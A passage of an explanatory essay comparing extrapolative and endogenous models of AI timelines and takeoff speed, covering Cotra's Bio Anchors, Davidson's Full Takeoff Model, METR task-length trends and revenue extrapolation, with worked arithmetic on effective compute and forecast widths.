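# Extrapolative and Endogenous Models of AI Timelines and Takeoff: Forecast Width and the Probability of Long Timelines

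## What the two kinds of model assume

An AI *timeline* is the date at which AI reaches some stated level of ability. Since about 2020, much of the work on forecasting these dates has focused on the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Developers can measure this computation, it has grown quickly for more than a decade, and systems trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A forecaster can therefore guess how much computation is needed to train a very capable AI, then estimate when someone will first have that much.

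An *extrapolative* model extends the trends in hardware, software and spending along paths fixed in advance, regardless of how AI itself might change them. The best-known example is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. An *endogenous* model computes the growth rates of all three from investment, research effort and the share of work that AI has taken over. The best-known example is Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023.

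Extrapolative and endogenous models can start from the same assumption about what advanced AI requires and still give different dates, with different amounts of uncertainty. If AI speeds up the research and investment that produce it, a forecast that omits this effect may put too much probability on late arrival. It is hard to establish whether such a forecast does overstate that probability, and which kind of model gives the wider spread of dates.

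### Effective compute

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training runs use so many that forecasters count them in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. An increase from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP is three OOMs.

A raw count of FLOP misses half the story, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, cites measurements in which the computation needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. *Effective compute* takes this into account by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

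effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run, each dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, and the company's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The run uses 10^26 physical FLOP, which counts as 10^27 effective FLOP because a developer with 2020 algorithms would have needed 10^27 FLOP to get the same result.

Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates:

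growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

These growth rates can be added exactly when they are in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, but not when they are yearly percentages. A 100% rise and a 50% rise together make a 200% rise, since 2 × 1.5 = 3. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or about 0.6 OOMs a year from hardware and spending together. Epoch's range for algorithms adds 0.2 to 0.4 OOMs a year, so on these figures effective compute has been growing by about 0.8 to 1 OOM a year.

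The other input is the *training requirement*, the effective compute that a forecaster assumes is enough to train AI of the stated ability, measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the largest training run so far used an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP and the requirement is 10^36 FLOP, effective compute must grow by nine OOMs, which takes ten years at 0.9 OOMs a year.

Both kinds of model assume that some quantity of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that quantity. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report states this assumption explicitly, and it is a strong one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates efficiency gains, where a new system does an old task with less compute or data, from capability gains, where it does something no earlier system could do. Effective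 compute counts both as savings in computation. Epoch AI acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out the supply and quality of data. Anyone who thinks general AI requires a discovery that no amount of computation could replace has reason to distrust both kinds of model, and adding feedback from AI to research doesn't remove the objection.

### Three ways to set the growth rates

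The models differ in where their three growth rates come from. They fall on a three-step scale rather than into two distinct groups, and each step allows more factors to affect the rates.

In an extrapolative model, the forecaster first sets the path that each trend will follow. The path can include changes, such as a slowdown in spending in 2030 because nobody can keep doubling a budget forever. But nothing that happens inside the model, including the arrival of impressive AI, alters the path.

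At the second step, progress depends on human investment. The usual tool is a *semi-endogenous growth model*, in which research effort produces progress but each further gain takes more effort. The version in GATE, which has the same form for hardware and for software, is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency, I is spending on research, and θ sets the overall scale. When φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. When λ is below 1, doubling spending less than doubles the pace of progress, for instance because research teams duplicate one another's work. When λ is 1, a single number summarizes the relationship. This number, the *returns to research*, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It equals 1/φ, so a φ of 0.8 gives 1.25 doublings. Unlike a fixed trend, this equation makes the pace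 of progress depend on research spending. If spending stays flat, software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The third step adds AI to the inputs. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a research project and keeps up with the people who used to do them. The staff can then concentrate on the other half, and the project gets twice as much done. In general, automating a share f of the work multiplies output by at least 1/(1−f), so automating nine tenths multiplies it by at least 10. Faster research produces better AI, which automates more research. Investment can create a second feedback loop. In Epoch AI's model, automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research.

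Economists call a quantity *endogenous* when the model determines it, and they used the idea long before it was applied to AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, drew on endogenous growth theory to explain why world output grew faster and faster over the past 10,000 years. In this account, rising output increased the stocks of labour, capital and technology, which raised output further.

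The table uses invented numbers to show how the three steps can change a forecast date. In every row, effective compute must grow by nine OOMs, and it grows by 0.9 OOMs a year for the first five years. After that, the growth rate differs between rows.

| Growth after year five (OOMs per year) | Software | FLOP per dollar | Spending | Total | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trends | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 |
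| Human investment alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 15 |
| Human investment plus AI | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

In the second row, investors run short of money and software research gets harder, so arrival comes five years later. In the third row, AI more than makes up for the shortfall. If AI contributed only enough to bring the total up to 0.9, arrival would take ten years, as with fixed trends. Past growth may therefore continue only because AI takes over as human investment slows, so a fixed trend isn't necessarily the forecast for a world where AI gives no help. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly criticizes straight-line extrapolation for leaving out limits on chips, investment and recruitment, which would bend the line down, and automated research, which would bend it up.

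The second row need not be the slow one, either, because investors might respond to AI's promise by spending faster than the past trend, as Davidson expects. The middle step is still worth running, because comparing the same model with automation switched off and on is the cleanest way to measure what the feedback contributes.

A single model can take some inputs as given and calculate others. One example is Thomas Kwa's model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The model takes computing power and the number of human researchers as given, with growth that slows on a preset schedule after 2029, and calculates software progress and the automated share of research.

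The third step is no longer hypothetical. In November 2026 METR released an analysis of internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Forecasters use the term *uplift* for the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. The size of the uplift is still open to debate, because METR's range for the overall speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

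### Dates, durations and milestones

A timeline is a date, while *takeoff speed* is the time between two stated levels of AI ability. Davidson measures it from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could readily automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year by giving it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. The *effective FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform every cognitive task than to train AI that can perform 20% of them.

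Others define takeoff with different endpoints. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the AI Futures Project gives a takeoff of 1.5 years at full speed, measured from the full automation of coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Comparing this figure with one of Davidson's would therefore reveal very little.

Forecast dates are also hard to compare, because they refer to different milestones. Bio Anchors forecasts *transformative AI*, which changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson's milestone is a higher bar, since it requires that all cognitive tasks can be readily automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a much narrower milestone, the *Automated Coder*, defined as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using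 AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* meets a similar test for a company's whole research staff. Coding could be automated years before the rest of cognitive work, so a forecast for one does not refute a forecast for the other.

The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap might reflect the time it takes to put AI to work, but much of it probably comes from the wording, since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues also separate the first appearance of an ability from its wide deployment, and both from measurable effects on the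 economy, so a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great change in employment before 2045 could both be right.

### Reading a forecast

Nobody knows the training requirement or the returns to research, so forecasters give a range for each. A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing every uncertain number at random from its range and recording the resulting date. These dates form the forecast. Half fall before the *median*, a tenth before the 10th percentile, and a tenth after the 90th. The span between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the *10–90 interval*, is a convenient measure of the forecast's width. The *right tail* is the probability assigned to late dates, including "not this century".

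These distributions usually have a long tail of late dates, because AI can't arrive in the past but there is no limit to how late it can arrive. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for automated coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. Only five of the more than 57 years between the 10th and 90th percentiles fall before the median. The group has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape is typical.

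The median length of takeoff can differ from the gap between the median dates for its start and end. In the published *Monte Carlo analysis* of Davidson's model, the median takeoff is 2.9 years, although the median dates for 20% automation and full automation, 2038.3 and 2043.3, are five years apart. The two median dates need not come from the same run, a minority of very slow takeoffs pushes the full-automation dates later, and the takeoff figures count only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Only 89% of the runs reach full automation before 2100, so the 90th percentile is given as "2100 or later" and an interval ending there has no definite length. A fair comparison in such a case uses the probability of arrival after 2100 or a lower pair of percentiles.

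It is easy to run width and lateness together, since a forecast with a long right tail seems to be both wide and late. Here are two invented forecasts for the same milestone:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10–90 interval | Chance of arrival after 2050 | Chance of arrival after 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 2035 | 2050 | 2065 | 30 years | 50% | 3% |
| Forecast B | 2028 | 2040 | 2090 | 62 years | 35% | 13% |

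Forecast B's median is ten years earlier than Forecast A's, and its interval is twice as wide. Forecast B gives less probability than Forecast A to arrival after 2050, but about four times as much to arrival after 2080. Which forecast gives more probability to late arrival therefore depends on the year chosen as the cutoff.

Published forecasts can differ in the same way. In Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, the October 2022 prediction from the forecasting platform Metaculus has a median of 2039 and a 10th–90th percentile interval from 2025 to 2193. Cotra's personal forecast from the same year has a median of 2040 and an interval from 2026 to 2077. The milestones differ, and Epoch filled in some percentiles by fitting a curve, so the exact widths are not very reliable. Still, the medians are a year apart, while the Metaculus interval is more than three times as long as Cotra's.

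A reader can calculate a forecast's width from its published percentiles alone. To judge whether its dates are too late, the reader also needs evidence from outside the model about how fast effective compute has grown and how much AI now adds to that growth.

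## Forecasts that extend trends

For every year up to 2100, Bio Anchors compares the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation that the best-funded developer could afford. Its probability that such a training run is affordable by 2050 is the chance that the computation needed has fallen below the affordable amount by then. Nearly all of the forecast's uncertainty is about how much computation is needed.

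### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from the one known example of general intelligence. Her central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, and that an AI built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times as much to do transformative work. That is only the cost of running the system. Training costs far more, and for three of her six estimates, or *anchors*, she calculates it roughly like this:

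training FLOP = FLOP per second of running × seconds per training example × number of examples

The number of examples needed to train a network grows roughly as its parameter count to the power 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Judging by existing networks, a system running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10^14 of them.

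The middle term is the *effective horizon length*, which is how long the system must act, at human pace, before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. That might be a second for predicting the next word and a year or more for learning a new profession. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. The requirement is proportional to this length, and a year has about 30 million seconds, so the horizon length alone can change the requirement by more than seven OOMs. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

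The other three anchors use different biological quantities. The genome anchor assumes long horizons but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and the evolution anchor starts from the computation all animal brains have done since the first neurons.

Cotra then adjusts both ends of the distribution. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and nobody had trained a transformative system for a similar sum. She therefore rules out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and discounts those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. She also gives a 10% chance that the requirement is above the range covered by the six anchors, and assumes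 that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

### Three trends and a worked example

The compute requirement falls as algorithms improve. Cotra assumes it halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a maximum total reduction. The best measurement she had, from image recognition, showed a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to reduce the compute needed for a narrow, well-measured task.

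Affordable computation rises because computation gets cheaper and spending grows. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, from 4 × 10^17 in 2025 to a ceiling of 10^24. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, to about $180 billion in 2040. Cotra caps this spending at 1% of the richest country's output. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts that cap at $233 billion for 2021, and it rises with the economy by about 3% a year. If spending keeps doubling every two years, it reaches the cap around 2043, at roughly $440 billion, and can then grow only as fast as the economy.

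For the medium-horizon anchor, the arithmetic runs as follows.

1. In 2020 the median requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. It halves every two years, so by 2040 it has fallen a thousandfold, to 3 × 10^31. That is the most that Cotra allows for this anchor.
2. In 2040 a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Multiplied by $180 billion, that makes 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about 0.8 OOMs short.
3. From then on only hardware and spending help. Together they add 0.27 OOMs a year, so the gap closes in 2043, at about the time spending reaches its cap. After that they would add only 0.13 OOMs a year.

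The table applies the same simplified method to all six anchors. The years in the last column assume that spending doubles every two years until it reaches the cap, and that the other trends also continue at their full rate until they reach their limits. Cotra's own curves level off gradually, so some of her dates are later than the table's.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction | Median affordable in about |
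|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2062 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2077 |
| None of these | larger still | 10% | – | – | not this century |

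### How a spread in FLOP becomes a spread in years

If effective compute grows at a constant speed, the conversion is a single division:

spread in years = spread of the requirement in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year

Before 2040, Cotra's trends for the medium-horizon anchor add up to about 0.42 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year: 0.15 from algorithms, 0.12 from hardware and 0.15 from spending. The medians of the short-horizon and evolution anchors are ten OOMs apart, which would take about 24 years to cover at that rate.

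In the table they take 42 years because the pace isn't constant. Spending growth slows in the early 2040s, and each anchor's algorithms eventually stop improving. The 2.5 OOMs between the short-horizon and genome anchors take seven years, while the three OOMs between the long-horizon and evolution anchors take 15. If the trends had continued at their pre-2040 pace, the evolution anchor's median would have become affordable around 2057.

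The late dates in Bio Anchors have two separate causes. Uncertainty about how much computation is needed spreads the forecast in both directions, while Cotra's assumption that every trend will slow stretches only the later part. A critic who thinks the report puts too much probability on the late 21st century can therefore accept all of her brain comparisons and still object to the assumed slowdowns.

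### The published distribution

Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts gives the model's 10th percentile as 2031, its median as 2052 and its 90th percentile as later than 2100. The cumulative probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which leaves 22% for later dates or never. The 10th percentile is 21 years before the median, and the 90th is more than 48 years after it.

Ten of those 22 percentage points come from the "none of these" row, so nearly half of the right tail depends on one judgement about whether the framework works at all, which evidence about chips or budgets can't settle. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible for that row, though not 50%. Raising it to 25% and scaling down the other weights increases the probability of arrival after 2100 to 35%. Setting it to zero and scaling up the others reduces that probability to 13%.

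These percentiles describe when a big enough training run becomes affordable. Transformative AI could arrive later if data or training environments delay it, or earlier if someone finds a cheaper route. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel, and rounded the median to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) reports that she put the chance of transformative AI at 18% by 2036, with anything from 2% to 45% defensible, and at about 80% this century, with a range of 60% to 90%. Her most aggressive plausible median was 2040 and her most conservative was 2090.

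The main distribution leaves out the uncertainty shown by that 50-year range of medians. Bio Anchors samples the requirement, including the brain's computation, the horizon length and the way data needs grow, but it does not sample the trends. Hardware prices and spending each follow one path, and each anchor has one halving time and one maximum reduction. Cotra varies these only in separate aggressive and conservative forecasts.

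Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* shows how much the fixed inputs matter. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events, answered questions that correspond to some of Cotra's trends. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years. Hadshar put these answers into the model and left Cotra's estimate of the requirement unchanged. Mostly because of the slower growth in spending, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the probability of arrival after 2100 rose from 22% to about 40%.

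The superforecasters' figure of $35 million was already too low by 2023, so 2090 isn't a serious rival forecast. But the 2090 result does show that the published width is a minimum within this framework. A version that also drew the trends at random would be wider. It could be wider on the early side too, since Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

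### Extrapolation without a brain

Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* is an alternative for readers who find the brain comparisons too speculative. It keeps the same three trends, in investment, hardware and algorithms, but derives the training requirement from *scaling laws*, which are equations, fitted to past training runs, that relate computation to how well a system predicts text.

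The threshold is based roughly on how much text a reader needs to tell an AI's writing from a person's. If the AI predicted human writing perfectly, no amount would be enough. Otherwise, the smaller its error per word, the more text the reader needs. If an AI could write something as long as a scientific paper without an ideal judge noticing the difference, it could presumably do the intellectual work of writing one. The scaling law gives the amount of computation at which the error becomes that small. This amount is an upper bound, because an AI can be useful without imitating human writing perfectly.

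The forecaster has to choose how long the passage must be, and the date depends heavily on that choice. Suppose the avoidable part of the error is proportional to computation to the power −0.15. Halving it doubles the length of passage that goes undetected and takes about 100 times as much computation, since 100^0.15 is about 2. If effective compute grows by 0.9 OOMs a year, each doubling of the required length delays the date by a little over two years, and a tenfold increase delays it by more than seven. A forecaster who is unsure whether the passage should be as long as a short memo or a whole book will get a wide distribution, even with no other uncertainty.

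#### Task length

The most popular extrapolation since 2025 is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, not on computation. METR times how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines an AI's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months among the newest. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, METR again found a doubling time of a little over four months for systems released since 2023.

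To turn this trend into a date, the forecaster extends the line and picks a horizon that counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project, which builds a more elaborate model from the trend, describes the choice of horizon as a guess about what would let AI take over a company's coding. For illustration, the table assumes a present horizon of one eight-hour working day.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
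|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.0 | 2.7 years | 4.6 years |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 11.3 | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

Even a 120-fold disagreement about the threshold, from one month to ten years, shifts the date by only two to four years. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% also delays the date, by 2.3 doublings, or 9 to 16 months, if an AI's horizon at 80% is a fifth of its horizon at 50%.

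A fast trend makes a forecast like this narrow even without good evidence about the threshold. The tasks are tidy and easy to score, so it is unclear whether a system with a one-year horizon on them could do a year of ordinary work. AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, but a horizon that keeps doubling at a steady rate is always finite. The AI Futures Project therefore concludes that the growth must eventually become faster than exponential. If that is right, extending the exponential trend gives dates that are too late, even before accounting for AI's contribution to research.

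#### Revenue

Revenue is the crudest of these trends, but it has the advantage that customers pay for what AI can actually do, however it scores on tests. According to figures the AI Futures Project used in December 2025, the leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth rate held, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

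Here too the threshold matters less than the growth rate. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AI that can do most human work. But if revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, lowering the threshold from $100 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 1.6 years, to 2030. If revenue only doubled each year, it would not reach $100 trillion until 2038. Growth does usually slow, since earlier technology sectors all levelled off at some point. The counterargument is that they levelled off because each had limited uses, whereas AI could in principle do any job. That may be true, but it assumes much of what the forecast is supposed to show. Competition could also make very capable AI cheap and keep revenue far below the value of the work it does.

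### Does a past trend already contain the feedback?

None of these forecasts explicitly includes AI's effect on its own development. The best argument for leaving it out is that a measured trend already reflects it. While the trend was being measured, investors saw impressive systems and bought more chips, revenue paid for research, and programmers used AI to write some of their code. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a separate term for AI's help may be counting the same help twice.

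Extrapolation also has a decent record by the standards of this field. The AI Futures Project points out that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both extended trends in computing power around 2000 and predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. It guesses that trend forecasts have generally done better than intuition. But these forecasts can be sensitive to the threshold chosen for human-level AI. Hans Moravec used a similar method to predict it for 2010, then revised the date to 2040.

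Some arithmetic shows what the defence requires. Treat the effective research effort behind a trend as human effort multiplied by the uplift from AI. Suppose that over five years human effort grew 30% a year, a 3.7-fold rise, while the uplift went from 1 to 1.1. Effective effort then rose about fourfold. In the semi-endogenous model, where each gain is harder than the last, it takes roughly another fourfold rise to keep progress on the same line for the next five years. Whether that happens depends on both factors:

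- If human effort keeps growing at 30% and the uplift again rises by a tenth, the trend continues and the defence works.
- If human effort slows to 15% a year, it only doubles. The trend then continues only if the uplift also doubles, to about 2.2.
- If human effort keeps growing at 30% and the uplift doubles, effective effort rises 7.4-fold and the trend line is too slow.

A trend therefore includes the *growth* in AI's contribution during the years measured. If the uplift from AI jumps once and then stays constant, progress speeds up temporarily. If the uplift keeps rising faster than it did in the data, progress will outpace the extrapolated trend for as long as that faster rise lasts. A modeller can add this feedback without double counting, as long as they subtract the growth already included in the trend.

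By this test the defence looks weaker in late 2026 than it did a few years earlier. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of development roughly doubled in a year and that AI caused most of the change, the uplift from AI is growing much faster than it did in the years behind most published trends. Fitting the trend to a shorter, more recent window helps. Strengthening feedback would produce the move from seven-month to four-month doublings in task length, but so would a burst of spending on new training methods, and the horizon data alone can't separate the two. A recent window can also make the forecast too fast, because computing budgets grew very quickly in those years. Extending the trend assumes that budgets will keep growing at that pace or that something else will replace that growth.

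The revenue trend is the most likely to include feedback from investment, because sales helped pay for the systems that generated the next year's sales. It is much less informative about automated research, most of which was still to come when the AI companies were earning $20 billion.

The defence that past trends already include feedback gives almost no support to Bio Anchors. Its evidence on algorithms came from the 2010s, when AI did practically none of the research, and Cotra assumed slower progress than that evidence showed. After 2025, its spending path doesn't extend a past trend. Epoch AI found that the cost of training runs grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022, while Cotra assumed 0.15 from 2025 and 0.01 once spending reaches its cap. There were good reasons to expect a slowdown, but Cotra assumed the slower rates instead of extrapolating them, so they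 don't include any feedback that was in the data.

The 3% growth rate is the hardest assumption to defend. As Grilo and Holm note, Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that would bring world economic growth to 20–30% a year if used wherever it was profitable. It would be strange if the AI just before it had no effect on growth. But a small effect would change the forecast only modestly. If growth rose from 3% to 6% in 2060 and nothing else changed, the largest affordable training run in 2100 would be about three times as big, a gain of half an OOM.

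That kind of correction can shift only some of the right tail. Of the 22 percentage points of probability that Cotra places after 2100, about 12 come from compute requirements that faster growth could meet by then. Faster growth would not move the other ten, because she assigned them to the possibility that none of her anchors is enough.

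## How Davidson's model makes growth depend on AI

Unlike Bio Anchors, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model lets AI affect the price of chips and the size of training budgets. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he kept Cotra's method of setting the training requirement and added the automation of AI research, which he split into many tasks. His central requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the median he takes from Bio Anchors, because his milestone is more demanding.

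Much of Davidson's model dates from 2022. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which contains his detailed argument, puts the largest training run as of July 2022 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The work was still a draft in March 2023, according to *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a notice of a talk he gave at the research organisation GovAI. The finished summary, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), came out on 27 June 2023. The model's inputs therefore describe an AI industry worth between $10 billion and $100 billion a year.

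### One time step

The model has three production functions, which are equations that turn inputs into output. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines human labour, capital such as machines and buildings, and AI running on effective compute. Labour and general productivity follow fixed paths, so even here some trends don't respond to AI. The rest goes round in a loop:

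1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Convert that figure into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate.
3. Combine people, AI and equipment to get the amount of research done in this step, and the economy's output.
4. Use the research to raise software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, use the output to raise spending, and start again.

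For the second item, the model needs a schedule that links computation to tasks. In Open Philanthropy's best-guess scenario, 10^32 effective FLOP is enough for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 is enough for all of them. The model's code places the other levels by a fixed rule and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective compute of the largest training run (FLOP) |
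|---|---|
| Just above 0% | 10^30 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

A task's weight is the share of all wages that people earned doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of manual jobs. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts working out what is wrong with a customer's pipes, for example, but not turning the wrench.

Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace the people who do it, but this condition seldom matters in the model. Davidson assumes that an AI able to do all cognitive work needs about 10^16 FLOP per second to run. If its training run used 10^36 FLOP over four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the same chips could then run 10^13 (ten trillion) copies, which would be more than enough. If training took less than about 10^28 FLOP, though, the chips used for it could run far fewer copies,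 and the computing power needed to run them would start to matter.

This example follows the model through a one-year step from invented starting values. Software is 100 times as efficient as in 2020, a dollar buys 10^19 FLOP, and the largest training run costs $100 billion. That run's effective compute is 100 × 10^19 × 10^11 = 10^32 FLOP, so AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy.

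Davidson expects AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the average job, so AI might already perform 40% of AI research tasks. Suppose this doubles the amount of research done during the year. Human effort alone would have added 20% to all the software research ever done and 8% to all the hardware research, but with AI's help it adds 40% and 16%. Suppose also that AI adds four percentage points to economic growth, and that training budgets would otherwise double every three years.

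| | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency multiplied by | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| FLOP per dollar multiplied by | 1.47 | 2.10 |
| Spending multiplied by | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Effective compute multiplied by | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Share of tasks AI can perform next year | 26% | 31% |

AI's help raises the year's progress from 0.37 to 0.62 OOMs. AI can then do more of the research at the start of the next year, so the difference between the two columns keeps growing.

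### From research spending to progress

The first two rows of the table come from Davidson's research equation:

technology = constant × (cumulative research input)^r

Technology here means either software efficiency or FLOP per dollar, and r is the returns to research. The equation is the semi-endogenous growth model in another form, with r equal to 1/φ.

Davidson estimated r from past research spending and progress. For hardware he got about 5, so doubling all the research ever done multiplies FLOP per dollar by 2^5, or 32. For software he got about 1.25, so a doubling multiplies efficiency by about 2.4.

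Technology grows r times as fast as cumulative research. Open Philanthropy estimates that cumulative hardware spending has recently grown about 5% a year, which implies 25% annual growth in FLOP per dollar. (All of Davidson's growth rates are continuously compounded, so they can be added.) At that rate, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.8 years, close to the 2.5 years that Cotra assumed. The two approaches therefore give nearly the same hardware forecast as long as research grows at its old pace. If research speeds up, Davidson's model predicts faster hardware progress than Cotra's trend, which doesn't account for the speedup.

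The software estimate is much shakier. Like Cotra, Davidson assumed slower progress than most measurements show, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years instead of every one to two. Because r is the growth of software divided by the growth of cumulative research, assuming slower progress lowers r in proportion. With a doubling time of 1.25 years and the same spending history, r would have been 2.5. Davidson estimates that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

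Progress depends on *cumulative* research, so a surge in annual spending speeds it up only gradually. If annual hardware spending suddenly starts growing at 17% a year instead of 5%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth, because most of it still comes from the slower years.

A sudden contribution from AI raises software growth immediately, but the effect soon fades. Suppose annual software research and its cumulative total are both growing at 25% a year, and AI then doubles the research done each year without improving any further. Software growth jumps from 31% to 62%, but falls back to about 36% after five years.

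The full model also penalizes duplicated research, as λ does in the semi-endogenous growth equation. It raises each period's research output to a power before adding it to the cumulative total. If that power were 0.7, ten times as much research in a year would count as only five times as much.

*review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the penalty covers more than its name suggests. Because it applies to all research output, it also discounts gains that come from AI making each researcher more productive, where duplication need not be a problem. The objection matters because Davidson ranks the penalty as the third most important parameter for takeoff speed.

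### Wake-up and the growth of spending

Davidson wrote at a time when companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. He thought that systems well short of full automation could add tens of *trillions* to annual output, and that investment would grow faster once enough people noticed. The model represents this with a threshold that he calls "wake-up". It comes when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which is worth about $3 trillion a year if half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour. (A footnote in the same summary gives the threshold as 3%.)

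On the schedule above, AI reaches 6% when the largest training run uses about 5 × 10^30 effective FLOP. Several growth rates then change at once:

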